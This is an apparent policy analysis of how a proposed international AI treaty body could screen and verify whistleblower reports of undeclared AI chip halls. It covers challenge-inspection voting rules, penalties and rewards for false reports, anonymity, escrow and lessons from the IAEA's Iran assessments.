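Two checks are independent if whatever would mislead one would not also mislead the other. Satellite images of cooling equipment and records of electricity use are not independent, because a cryptocurrency mine could mislead both. If every report that passes the satellite check, true or false, also passes the power check, the second confirmation adds nothing. The probability stays at 64 per cent, and ten more confirmations of that kind would not change it. Similarly, any number of witnesses who all read the same forged inventory count as one witness.

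Stricter screening loses more true reports. One check discards reports of two of the ten real halls, and requiring two confirmations discards 3.6 on average. Satellites may well miss a hall the size of the engineer's, so an 80 per cent chance of confirming it is probably too high. At 40 per cent, the first check would reject six in ten true reports. Staff should therefore keep unconfirmed reports on file. In the original example about 2 per cent of them are true, too few to justify inspections, but a later report from someone with no connection to the first source could justify one.

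### Checks that a fabricator has not prepared for

The draft by Scher and colleagues would provide a check that a look-alike building could not easily pass. It would track new AI chips from the factory and require states to register existing ones, so the treaty body could see whether about 4,000 chips were missing from the records. A rival can choose a building with the right power supply, but it would have to corrupt sales records in several countries to make chips seem to be missing. If this check also confirmed 80 per cent of true reports and 5 per cent of false ones, a confirmation would raise the probability that the report is true from the 15 per cent left by the look-alike trick to 74 per cent. The check would work less well for chips sold before the treaty, whose owners may have kept poor records.

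Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues treat interviews as separate from whistleblowing, because inspectors choose whom to question and those people may not want to reveal anything. They suggest that interviewees could agree on a lie but might struggle to tell it convincingly. Interviewing twenty people at the site would also hide the engineer among them, provided the inspectors had another reason for coming.

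Baker and colleagues expect national intelligence services to do much of the secret checking, since an international agency that spied would create new risks for its members. States with weak services could rely on states with stronger ones. But a government that planted an accusation could also provide the satellite image that confirms it, so at least one confirmation should come from evidence the treaty body obtained itself, such as commercial images or the chip records.

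When someone reports banned research, inspectors have little physical evidence to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests they could search published papers for clues, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear science. But a team working in secret would publish nothing.

The paper also proposes sting operations, in which officials invite researchers to join an illegal project that doesn't exist. An honest researcher who received such an invitation might report it at once. Her report would be false even though she had good reason to believe it, and a second researcher who had received the same invitation would seem to corroborate it. Whoever ran the stings would have to tell the treaty body about them, so more people would know the secret.

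### How the Atomic Energy Agency weighed intelligence on Iran

The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, has done this kind of screening on a large scale and published its reasoning. The annex to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) assessed signs that Iran had worked on a nuclear warhead. Much of the evidence came from one unnamed member state. This material, which the Agency learned of in 2005, ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. It described a project to secure uranium for a secret enrichment programme, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's nose to hold a new payload.

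The Agency first examined the documents. It found that they were technically complex, connected to one another, and included the routine correspondence one would expect from a working programme. It then met several times with the state that had supplied them, and asked what forensic tests it had done and who its sources were. More than ten member states provided other material, including procurement, travel and financial records. The Agency also gathered its own evidence from publications, satellite images, inspections and interviews with people involved, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had helped Iran.

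In one case, the Agency had strong indications that a foreign weapons expert had helped Iran with a system for setting off explosives. It confirmed through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds. These routes provided much stronger evidence that he was in Iran than of what he was there to do.

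Iran answered the documents in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment that called them "forged" and the data "fabricated". It focused on faults of form and format, but acknowledged that some of the names of people, places and organisations were real. Neither point settled much, because real bureaucracies also produce untidy paperwork and a competent forger would use real names. Inspectors were still right to take the faults of format seriously, since such faults had exposed the Niger papers as forgeries.

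The Agency judged the information to be "overall, credible" because its sources agreed on technical content, people, organisations and dates. This judgement applied to the evidence as a whole and did not guarantee each page.

The report's weakest point was the independence of its sources. The Agency called them independent, but the report did not name the member states or explain how it had ruled out a common origin. Ten governments that share intelligence may all be repeating one informant. IPS News noted that the sourcing was thin for work after 2003. One unnamed state had reported that Iran tried to make parts of a neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction in a bomb, and two had reported that it did computer modelling in 2008 and 2009. The Agency acknowledged that it understood the later years less well.

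Two other features of the case would worry a careful screener. In May 2008 the Agency could not show Iran any link between the uranium project and the missile project, but it later examined documents that supplied one. A genuine archive can yield such documents late, but so can a forger who has learned which piece is missing. That is a reason not to tell suppliers where their evidence is weak. The Agency also wrote that Iran's vague answers, and its clearing of a suspect site in Tehran, had increased its concern. Evasion is a fair reason to look harder, but counting it as evidence for the accusation comes close to the error over Iraq's aluminium tubes, where analysts treated a true explanation as a cover story.

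In its follow-up assessment, the IAEA (2015) again found the earlier information credible overall. It concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards, but it reported no credible indications of weapons work after 2009. Some of the documents may still have been forged, but the case for a real programme looks much stronger than Iran's claim of wholesale forgery.

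### Treaty rules against abusive requests

An inspection tests whether a report is true, so it needs less proof than a punishment. If a report is 64 per cent likely to be true, it makes sense to inspect the building, even though about one visit in three would find nothing, but that likelihood is far too weak a basis for bombing it. The draft agreement requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for military action, which are almost the same condition, and it defines neither. A negotiated text should at least set a far higher standard for force.

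States have mostly guarded against bad accusations by regulating each other's inspection requests. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article requires members to refrain from unfounded requests. An inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request because it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of the Council's members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both countries have seats, the inspection proceeds if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

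The Council examines the request again after the inspectors report. If it finds that the accuser abused its right, it considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. No member had requested a challenge inspection by mid-2026, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, so nobody knows how well these rules work.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection takes place only if at least 30 of the 51 Council members approve it. The text published by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to run the treaty, gives the accused state 72 hours to explain itself before the vote. The accuser and the accused may speak in the Council's debate but not vote. Penalties for a frivolous or abusive request include suspending the accuser's rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. These are harsher than having to pay a share of the travel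 bill, but they are equally untested.

The chemical weapons rules let doubtful requests through and deal with abuse afterwards, whereas the test-ban rules are meant to stop such requests at the start. The chemical model suits hidden chips better, because a crew with lorries could empty a data hall in three days, while a nuclear explosion leaves underground traces that a state cannot remove in that time.

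Asking the accused for an explanation takes little effort and sometimes resolves an honest mistake. Open Nuclear Network (2024) observed that the test-ban treaty's procedure for consultation and clarification has received far less attention than its sensors and inspections. Asking about the engineer's hall, though, would also warn the accused. The treaty body could reduce the harm by waiting to ask until it calls the inspection, since the draft then allows officials to watch the site and search departing vehicles.

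### Consensus or a majority

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its main safeguard for the accuser. Under their draft, any member of the treaty may request an inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus, so either of its two initial members could block an inspection anywhere. The version of the treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires a majority instead, but its article on inspections doesn't fix the size of the Council. With two members, a majority is both of them, so each would keep its veto, while with five, three could send inspectors over the objection of the accused.

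| Rule | What it takes to stop an inspection | Effect on a planted report | Effect on a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Three-quarters of the Council, without the accuser and accused | The inspection usually goes ahead and finds nothing; the accuser may have to pay | The inspection goes ahead |
| Test-ban treaty | Fewer than 30 of 51 votes in favour | Likely to fail without technical data | May fail for lack of data or votes |
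| Draft, consensus | An objection from Washington or Beijing | Fails against either of them; elsewhere both must believe it | Fails if either wants to protect the site |
| Website version, majority | Half the Council, if it has an even number of members; otherwise more than half | Succeeds if the accuser persuades or controls enough members | Succeeds if enough members believe it |

Requiring consensus between the United States and China helps protect third countries against planted reports. If China fabricated a report of an undeclared hall in France, it would still have to convince the United States, which has its own satellites and reasons for doubt. Agreement between two suspicious rivals is a fairly good screen. But the rule doesn't help determine whether reports the two countries make about each other are true. The American government would veto an inspection of one of its military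 sites whether the report was forged or accurate, so outsiders could learn little from the refusal.

Vetoing an inspection does not settle the accusation, either. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under a treaty with no formal inspection process. Under the AI draft, Washington would already have a copy of any report about China. If Beijing blocked the inspection, the Americans would have a report that was perhaps 64 per cent likely to be true and a treaty article that permits military action as a last resort. The veto is meant to reassure the two powers, but it could push a frightened one towards force by blocking the safer way to check the report.

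A majority vote carries the opposite risk, that an accuser with enough allies on the Council could send inspectors into a rival's most sensitive sites on thin evidence. Both versions would still require the accused and the accuser to approve the inspectors, which is a safeguard but also a way to stall. The host must open the site within 24 hours, but neither text sets a deadline for agreeing on the team or a procedure for when the host rejects every name on the list.

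The voting rule in the chemical treaty would handle both risks better if the treaty body's staff had to certify that a report had passed the earlier screening before any request went forward. The draft cannot simply copy this rule, because it bars the accuser and the accused from voting. The Council has only two members, so nobody would be left to decide a dispute between them. The two powers would have to admit other states to the Council or hand such cases to a neutral panel, and either step would mean giving up the control that the draft offers them as a reason to join.

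A host country could still refuse inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia halted on-site inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022. The treaty gave American inspectors a right of access but could not force Russia to let them in.

### Using up the limit

Both versions allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The limit stops a hostile state from harassing a rival with endless visits, but it also lets anyone who can invent reports use up the year's inspections.

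Suppose that all 100 reports in the original example concern one country and that inspectors visit every site that passes one check. They make about 12 or 13 visits, well within the annual limit of 20, and find eight of the ten real halls. If the false reports all point to look-alike buildings, 53 sites pass. Inspectors who visited 20 of them at random would find about three halls before having to stop until the next year. A second check on the chip records would cut the list to about nine sites, six or seven of them real.

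A fabricator who picked ordinary buildings would need about 400 false reports to get 20 past a single check. If they picked look-alikes, 40 would be enough. AI can write 40 detailed reports in an afternoon, so most of the work would be finding the buildings. That would be easiest for the accused state, which knows its own territory. If it secretly reported 20 of its own harmless sites in January, no visits would be left when the engineer's report arrived in March.

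Under the consensus version, a Chinese government that wanted to use up the limit could approve inspections of harmless sites and veto the rest, though the Americans could object if they noticed the pattern. China could also refuse to raise the limit, since that takes consensus too. Under the majority version, other members could raise the limit once they saw what was happening, provided the Council was large enough for them to outvote the accused.

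Penalties like those in the test-ban treaty would not solve this, because they fall on a state that makes an abusive request. The draft also lets the Council act on the treaty body's own analysis, and a flood of anonymous messages has no requesting state to suspend. The treaty body would be better protected if its staff ranked reports by the strength of their independent evidence, instead of taking them as they arrive, and held back perhaps five of the 20 visits for the second half of the year. If anyone could prove that the accused state had secretly reported a site itself, the visit to that site could be left out of the count. Five visits would still be few for a country with ten hidden halls, and they would not help the engineer if her government could veto the inspection.

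## Punishing false reports without silencing true ones

Screening can keep a false report from sending inspectors to the wrong building, but it doesn't punish the liar, who can try again. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains no penalty for a knowingly false report, and governments that fear planted accusations will probably ask for one. But honest people also make mistakes, and a technician who could go to prison for miscounting has a good reason to keep quiet.

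### Two rules for a report that proves wrong

A treaty could punish anyone whose report proves untrue, or only those who knew it was untrue. The European Union chose the second rule. Article 23 of its Whistleblower Directive requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for people shown to have knowingly reported false information, and to provide for compensation for the resulting damage. It also requires penalties for anyone who retaliates, obstructs a report or reveals a reporter's identity. Each state decides the size of the penalties.

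The penalty needed to deter a false report depends on whether the liar benefits even when he is exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lie is worth 1 to him and investigators expose him half the time. If he benefits as soon as he sends the report, because the headlines embarrass the accused government even if inspectors later find nothing, he gains 1 for certain and is penalized half the time, so only a penalty above 2 deters him. If he benefits only when nobody exposes him, any penalty above 1 is enough.

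Suppose the engineer is 80 per cent sure that the chips in the hall are undeclared. Under the first rule, she has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 per cent chance of paying the penalty, so she stays silent if the penalty is above 4. A colleague who is only 60 per cent sure stays silent if it is above 1.5. A penalty just above 2 would stop the liar, but it would also silence the colleague and everyone else who is less than two-thirds sure.

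Under the second rule, a tribunal has to decide whether a mistaken reporter lied, and it will sometimes get this wrong. If it judges 5 per cent of honest errors to be lies, the colleague, who has a 40 per cent chance of being mistaken, has a 2 per cent chance of being punished. He will still report as long as the penalty is below 30.

Proving that someone lied is harder than proving that he was wrong, so the tribunal would also miss more liars. If it convicted one liar in ten instead of one in two, the penalty would have to exceed 10. A wide range of penalties would still deter liars without silencing the colleague. That range disappears only if the tribunal convicts fewer than one liar in thirty.

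The table gives the penalty above which each honest reporter stays silent. In the last two rows, she is also assumed to lose 0.5 to retaliation if she reports, whether or not she is right.

| Rule | Reporter who is 80% sure | Reporter who is 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Punish any untrue report | 4 | 1.5 |
| Punish only lies, with 5% of honest errors misjudged | 80 | 30 |
| Punish only lies, with 20% of honest errors misjudged | 20 | 7.5 |
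| Punish any untrue report, plus retaliation | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Punish only lies (5% misjudged), plus retaliation | 30 | 5 |

These calculations give little weight to a one in fifty chance of prison, but many people would give it more. The real thresholds for honest reporters are probably lower, which is a reason to keep penalties for individuals modest even under the second rule.

### What reporters already risk

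Retaliation already deters true reports, which much reduces how heavy a penalty for false ones can be, and it is common in the cases that researchers can study. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, a range given because the record was unclear in some cases. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. Only four (13 per cent) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

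The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and anonymous reporters seldom become famous. Beri and Baker therefore think the 13 per cent is too low for whistleblowers in general. The retaliation figure may be too high, since a dismissal makes a better news story than a quiet investigation. The cases also include no liars, so they cannot show whether a penalty would deter lying.

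The study is more useful on what deters honest people from reporting. At least 43 per cent of these whistleblowers worried about retaliation, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on their reports. They spoke up anyway, but those who kept quiet may have had stronger fears, and a penalty for being wrong would have added to them.

Beri and Baker also recommend an advice service that would help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach. For a treaty body, such a service might prevent more false reports than a penalty would. An adviser could explain to the engineer which chips the register covers before she accuses anyone, correcting an honest mistake that should not be punished.

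### Rewards and the temptation to lie

A reward makes both true and false reports more attractive. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models how rewards and penalties combine. A firm decides whether to break the law, an employee sees what it did and decides whether to report, and a court then rules. In the simplest version, the employee collects a reward if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty if it acquits, which amounts to the first rule.

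An employee gains from reporting when the odds of winning exceed the ratio of the penalty to the reward. Suppose the court convicts 80 per cent of guilty firms and 20 per cent of innocent ones. A true report then has odds of 4 to 1 and a false one 1 to 4. Any penalty between a quarter of the reward and four times the reward deters false reports without deterring true ones, so a penalty equal to the reward works. The upper limit is the same as in the engineer's case, but here the uncertainty comes from the court's errors, since the employee knows the truth.

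If whistleblowers face retaliation, a sufficient reward is the penalty plus twice their loss from retaliation. For example, if the penalty and the loss are both 1, a reward of 3 is enough. If the loss is greater than the reward, nobody reports.

A second version gives a whistleblower accused of lying a separate trial, much like the second rule. An honest employee is then punished only if the first court wrongly acquits the firm and the second wrongly convicts her. With error rates of 20 and 5 per cent, her chance of being punished is 1 in 100.

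Raising the standard of proof against the firm discourages both liars and honest reporters. In the model, only greater accuracy is sure to help, because it separates the two groups. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward schemes are not viable where courts are imprecise, protection is weak or penalties for lying are mild, and they kept this conclusion in the published version (2021). A new treaty body would be fairly accurate about racks of chips and much less accurate about banned research. If members want rewards at all, it would be safer to begin by paying only for reports about chips.

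The model also applies to rules that make people report at home first. Buccirossi and colleagues advise against making internal reporting a condition of a reward, because if the top managers are the wrongdoers, an internal channel lets them find out who knows and buy that person's silence. A government hiding a hall could do the same with its own complaints office.

*A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), by the economist Yehonatan Givati, leaves out the possibility that a court exposes and punishes the liar. It finds that the best reward does not steadily rise or fall as the risk of false reports grows, so cutting rewards is not always the right response to lying. When that risk is small, paying whistleblowers works better than hiring more investigators. Beri and Baker explain that the harm in Givati's model comes from false reports that succeed, because firms that expect a fine whether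 or not they comply have less reason to comply. For a treaty body, even a false report that fails may do harm by using up one of the year's inspections.

Evidence from real programmes is somewhat reassuring. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied American appeals-court decisions that raised the rewards for exposing fraud against the government. Larger rewards led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the additional cases were not mostly baseless. A FREE Policy Brief reports only a few anecdotal cases of malicious reports in the United States, but it bases this on a review that Spagnolo co-wrote.

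Europe has been warier of rewards than the United States. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, describe considerable differences between the two on both rewards and legal protection. The American record concerns people who hoped for money, so it provides little evidence about accusations planted by foreign governments to trigger an inspection.

### Protection in a laboratory experiment

People may file false reports to gain whistleblower protection, even when there is no reward. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested this in *Whistleblower Protection* with 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, participants played in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a passive third party. The employer chose whether to misbehave, which earned her money and harmed the third party. The employee saw her choice and could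 ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor knew only whether a report had arrived. An investigation cost him something but always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee, and she profited from doing so if he was less productive than his replacement.

The researchers varied what it took for an employee to be protected from dismissal. In one version, any report was enough, which they called "belief-based" protection in an earlier paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017). In another, the prosecutor also had to investigate. In the strictest, the investigation had to confirm the misbehaviour, which corresponds to "fact-based" protection. The table shows percentages.

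| | No protection | Any report | Any investigated report | Confirmed reports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76 | 97 | 90 | 92 |
| Less productive employees who reported falsely | 23 | 81 | 72 | 19 |
| More productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| More productive employees who reported falsely | 14 | 38 | 27 | 5 |
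| Reports that were true | 71 | 58 | 54 | 76 |
| Reports that led to an investigation | 93 | 65 | 79 | 79 |

Belief-based protection brought in more true reports and far more false ones, and prosecutors responded by investigating less. As a result, 38 per cent of misbehaviour went undetected, compared with 29 per cent without any protection. Protection did not reduce misbehaviour either. In two further treatments where the employer gained nothing by replacing her weaker employees, protection reduced misbehaviour somewhat, but prosecutors again investigated fewer reports.

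Fact-based protection removed most of the false reports without reducing the true ones. The 2017 paper's conclusion was fairly hopeful, but the final version is more cautious because prosecutors investigated no more often even though the reports had become much more reliable. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may give reports too little weight when they know the reporters are protected. A treaty body could counter this by publishing how many of its reports inspectors have confirmed.

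The experiment did not test honest mistakes, which matter for the engineer, because employees always knew whether the employer had misbehaved. Fact-based protection did not reduce true reports, partly because no reporter was ever only 60 per cent sure. Verdicts also came at once and liars faced no penalty, as Buccirossi and colleagues pointed out in objecting to the 2017 version. Mechtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that false claims are probably rarer in real workplaces, where they can ruin a career.

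The results still support treating immunity and benefits differently. A reporter should be immune from punishment if she reasonably believed her report, because an honest reporter needs immunity most when she turns out to be wrong. Payments can wait until the report is confirmed. Asylum is a harder case. Curveball apparently lied to get it, but the engineer needs refuge at once, and she can never confirm her report if the accused government vetoes the inspection. Temporary asylum, which the host could withdraw only after a finding that the reporter had lied, would suit both cases better than granting asylum outright or withholding it until the report is confirmed.

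### Two people and 14,000 tips

The long-running reward programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, shows what a large reporting channel receives. The programme pays only for original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the 2026 fiscal year, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). That is about one award for every 400 tips, although awards are often for tips from earlier years.

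The SEC's tip totals overstate how many people submit tips. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC recorded 24,980 tips, and more than 14,000 came from just two people, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024). The same two had sent nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 tips the year before. Without their tips, the total fell from 12,322 in 2022 to roughly 11,000 in 2024, so the apparent rapid growth came mostly from those two people.

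Neither of them had to fabricate anything to cause trouble, since staff still had to deal with what they sent. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees handle all the tips. AI may add to the number of tips. Jarvis (2026) reported in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblower lawyers say AI is leading to a surge, though the SEC's own total was slightly lower than the year before.

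Since 2020 the SEC has been able to bar people permanently from applying for awards if they give it false information or repeatedly file frivolous applications. People who are barred can still send tips without asking for money. Anyone who wants an award must submit their tips under penalty of perjury. The law professor Amanda Rose, whom Buccirossi and colleagues quote, thought this was probably enough to deter outright fabrication. She worried more that a large bounty might lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious and so to make sincere but mistaken reports.

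A treaty body could limit the number of reports without punishing anyone. It might accept only one open report per person about each site and merge repeats into one file. This would stop two obsessive people from flooding it with reports, but not a state using a thousand invented accounts.

### When a state is behind the lie

A state that plants an accusation can shield the accuser from punishment. The accuser may live in its territory, use a false name or not exist, and if a court does fine him, the state can pay. The penalty of 2 that deters a private liar would not deter him, and a penalty of 30 would do little more. Harsh personal penalties would therefore fall mainly on private liars and honest people who made mistakes.

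The alternative is to penalise the state, as the test-ban treaty would for abusive inspection requests. But planted reports arrive through individuals, so the treaty body would first have to trace them to a state. If it traced 35 per cent, the share of manipulation incidents that the European Union's diplomatic service could attribute to a country in 2025, the penalty would have to be almost three times the state's gain from the lie to deter it.

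Tracing could also let a government get a rival penalised by sending a false report about itself and leaving clues that point to the rival. To penalise a state, the treaty body should therefore require stronger proof than it needs to dismiss a report, including proof that officials knew the accusation was false. A government whose intelligence service passes on false information by honest mistake deserves the same protection as an engineer who does.

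The United States and China could probably veto any formal penalty against themselves, but some consequences would not need a vote. The treaty body's staff could publish their findings about a state that planted a false report, and for the next few years they could decline to count its evidence as corroboration. The state would then lose something it values, the ability to have its genuine accusations believed. The treaty could also require the state to pay for the wasted inspection and compensate the accused, though the state might refuse.

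### Anonymous reporters who can answer questions

Anonymity protects honest people from retaliation, but it also protects liars from penalties. Beri and Baker favour letting people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and expect this to bring in more reports. The SEC allows anonymous tips if a lawyer submits them, but the tipster must give her name before collecting an award. The same rule would suit a treaty body. People who did not seek an award could remain anonymous, while anyone who did would have to identify herself and risk a penalty for lying.

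Staff can question an anonymous accuser if the reporting channel carries messages both ways. SecureDrop, a free program that many newsrooms use, works like this. A source connects through the Tor network, which hides her location, and receives a random codename. She later logs in with it to read the journalists' questions and reply without revealing who she is. An accuser who had invented a data hall would have to keep making up consistent answers, while an engineer who had seen a real one could describe it.

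Staff would still have to avoid giving her assignments, and each login would put her at more risk, especially in a country that monitors internet traffic. A lawyer abroad could carry the messages instead, if she could reach one safely.

### Holding a report until a second arrives

Many people would report a violation if someone else had already done so, but few want to be first. In 2012 Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, and Cait Unkovic proposed an information escrow to address this. A person deposits an accusation with a trusted third party, who passes it on only if certain conditions are met, for instance if someone else accuses the same person. Callisto, an American non-profit, has used a similar matching system for reports of sexual assault.

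The escrow holder would keep the engineer's report of the hall sealed until a colleague reported the hall too, so a false report from someone acting alone would never be released. The accused government would not learn of the engineer's report while it was sealed, and she would not have to face the government alone once it was released.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people know about a hidden hall and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 87 per cent, but the chance of two or more is only 60 per cent. Escrow, which holds a report until a second one arrives, therefore loses many true reports unless it makes people more willing to report. If it doubled each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of two or more reports would be 92 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a single report through the ordinary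 channel. Suppose instead that the site is lawful and each of the 40 has a 0.5 per cent chance of making a false report. Requiring a second report would cut the chance of a false alarm from 18 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

Escrow works badly in small teams. If five people are doing banned research and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 23 per cent and the chance of at least two is about 2 per cent. Doubling each person's chance of reporting raises the chance of at least two reports to only 8 per cent. Escrow also gives little protection against planted accusations, because a state can send two agents as easily as one.

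Delay is also a problem, since the engineer's hall could finish a large training run in days. When she deposited her report, she could set a deadline after which the holder would release it even without a second report, and she could choose to release it at once if she lost her job. The holder could also count sales records that show missing chips as the second report. The holder would have to be independent of the treaty body, or exempt from the draft's rule on sharing everything with Washington and Beijing.

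### Adding noise on purpose

If inspectors visit only reported sites, a government can infer from their arrival that it has an informant. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied this problem in *Crime, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (2019). According to a summary by Mechtenberg and colleagues, investigators do best to commit in advance to investigations that do not follow the reports too closely, so that a wrongdoer cannot tell whether anyone has informed on him.

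Suppose someone reports 20 of 100 sites. If inspectors visit only those 20, every visit reveals that there was a report. If they instead visit 80 per cent of the reported sites and 20 per cent of the others, they visit 16 of each, and a visited site has only a 50 per cent chance of having been reported. The government then can't be sure from a visit that there is an informant to look for.

Under the draft, half of those 32 visits would go to sites that nobody had reported, four reported sites would get no visit, and the total would exceed the annual limit of 20 in any one country. Routine visits to declared data centres could provide the noise without extra visits, because inspectors have to go there anyway. They would not help the engineer much, because her hall is not on the register. Nobody would believe that inspectors had come to an undeclared building by chance unless they regularly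 picked sites at random from a list of large electricity users.

The noise could also go into the reports. Suppose 50 employees each answer yes or no to whether they know of a breach, and a computer changes one in five of the no answers to yes. If one person really says yes, the system records about 11 yes answers, of which only about 9 per cent are real. Nobody could prove that a particular employee had accused the state. But the number of false yes answers would typically vary by about three from one round to the next, so the treaty body could not detect one real yes, though it could detect ten. Like the single-bit scheme, the method also gives inspectors no location, and it makes a penalty for lying impossible because no yes can be traced to a liar.

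### Who decides that a report was a lie

The accused state should not make this decision, because it has an interest in the answer, holds most of the evidence, and may be able to empty the hall before inspectors arrive. If its courts treated every mistaken report as a lie, the second rule would have the same effect as the first, and the colleague who is 60 per cent sure would again stay silent at any penalty above 1.5. If they also condemned three in ten true reports, he would have a 42 per cent chance of gaining and a 58 per cent chance of punishment. He would then stay silent at any penalty above about 0.7, which is too low to deter the liar.

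The reporter's host country is a poor judge for the opposite reason, since it may be a rival that welcomed the accusation or planted it. The Executive Council is also a poor choice, because the two great powers could use their vetoes in every case involving their own citizens. The treaty body's intake staff have a conflict of interest, because they might have to admit that they had misjudged a report.

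A standing panel of judges from countries with no stake in the case would be better. It could hear the reporter in private and require whoever accuses her of lying to prove that she knew the report was false. An inspection that found nothing would not be enough, because her government might have moved the chips or she might have been honestly wrong. If a veto had prevented an inspection, the panel should not be able to find her report false on the accused state's word. Otherwise, a government could block the inspection and then punish her for lacking confirmation.

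National courts would have to wait for the panel's ruling before trying anyone for false reporting, and they would have to accept a finding that the accuser had not lied. Because the panel might take months, the treaty would have to forbid dismissing or arresting her over the report in the meantime, and she should be able to leave the country. A government determined to punish her could still charge her with something else, such as a tax offence. The panel could examine whether that charge was a pretext, but it could not release her from jail.
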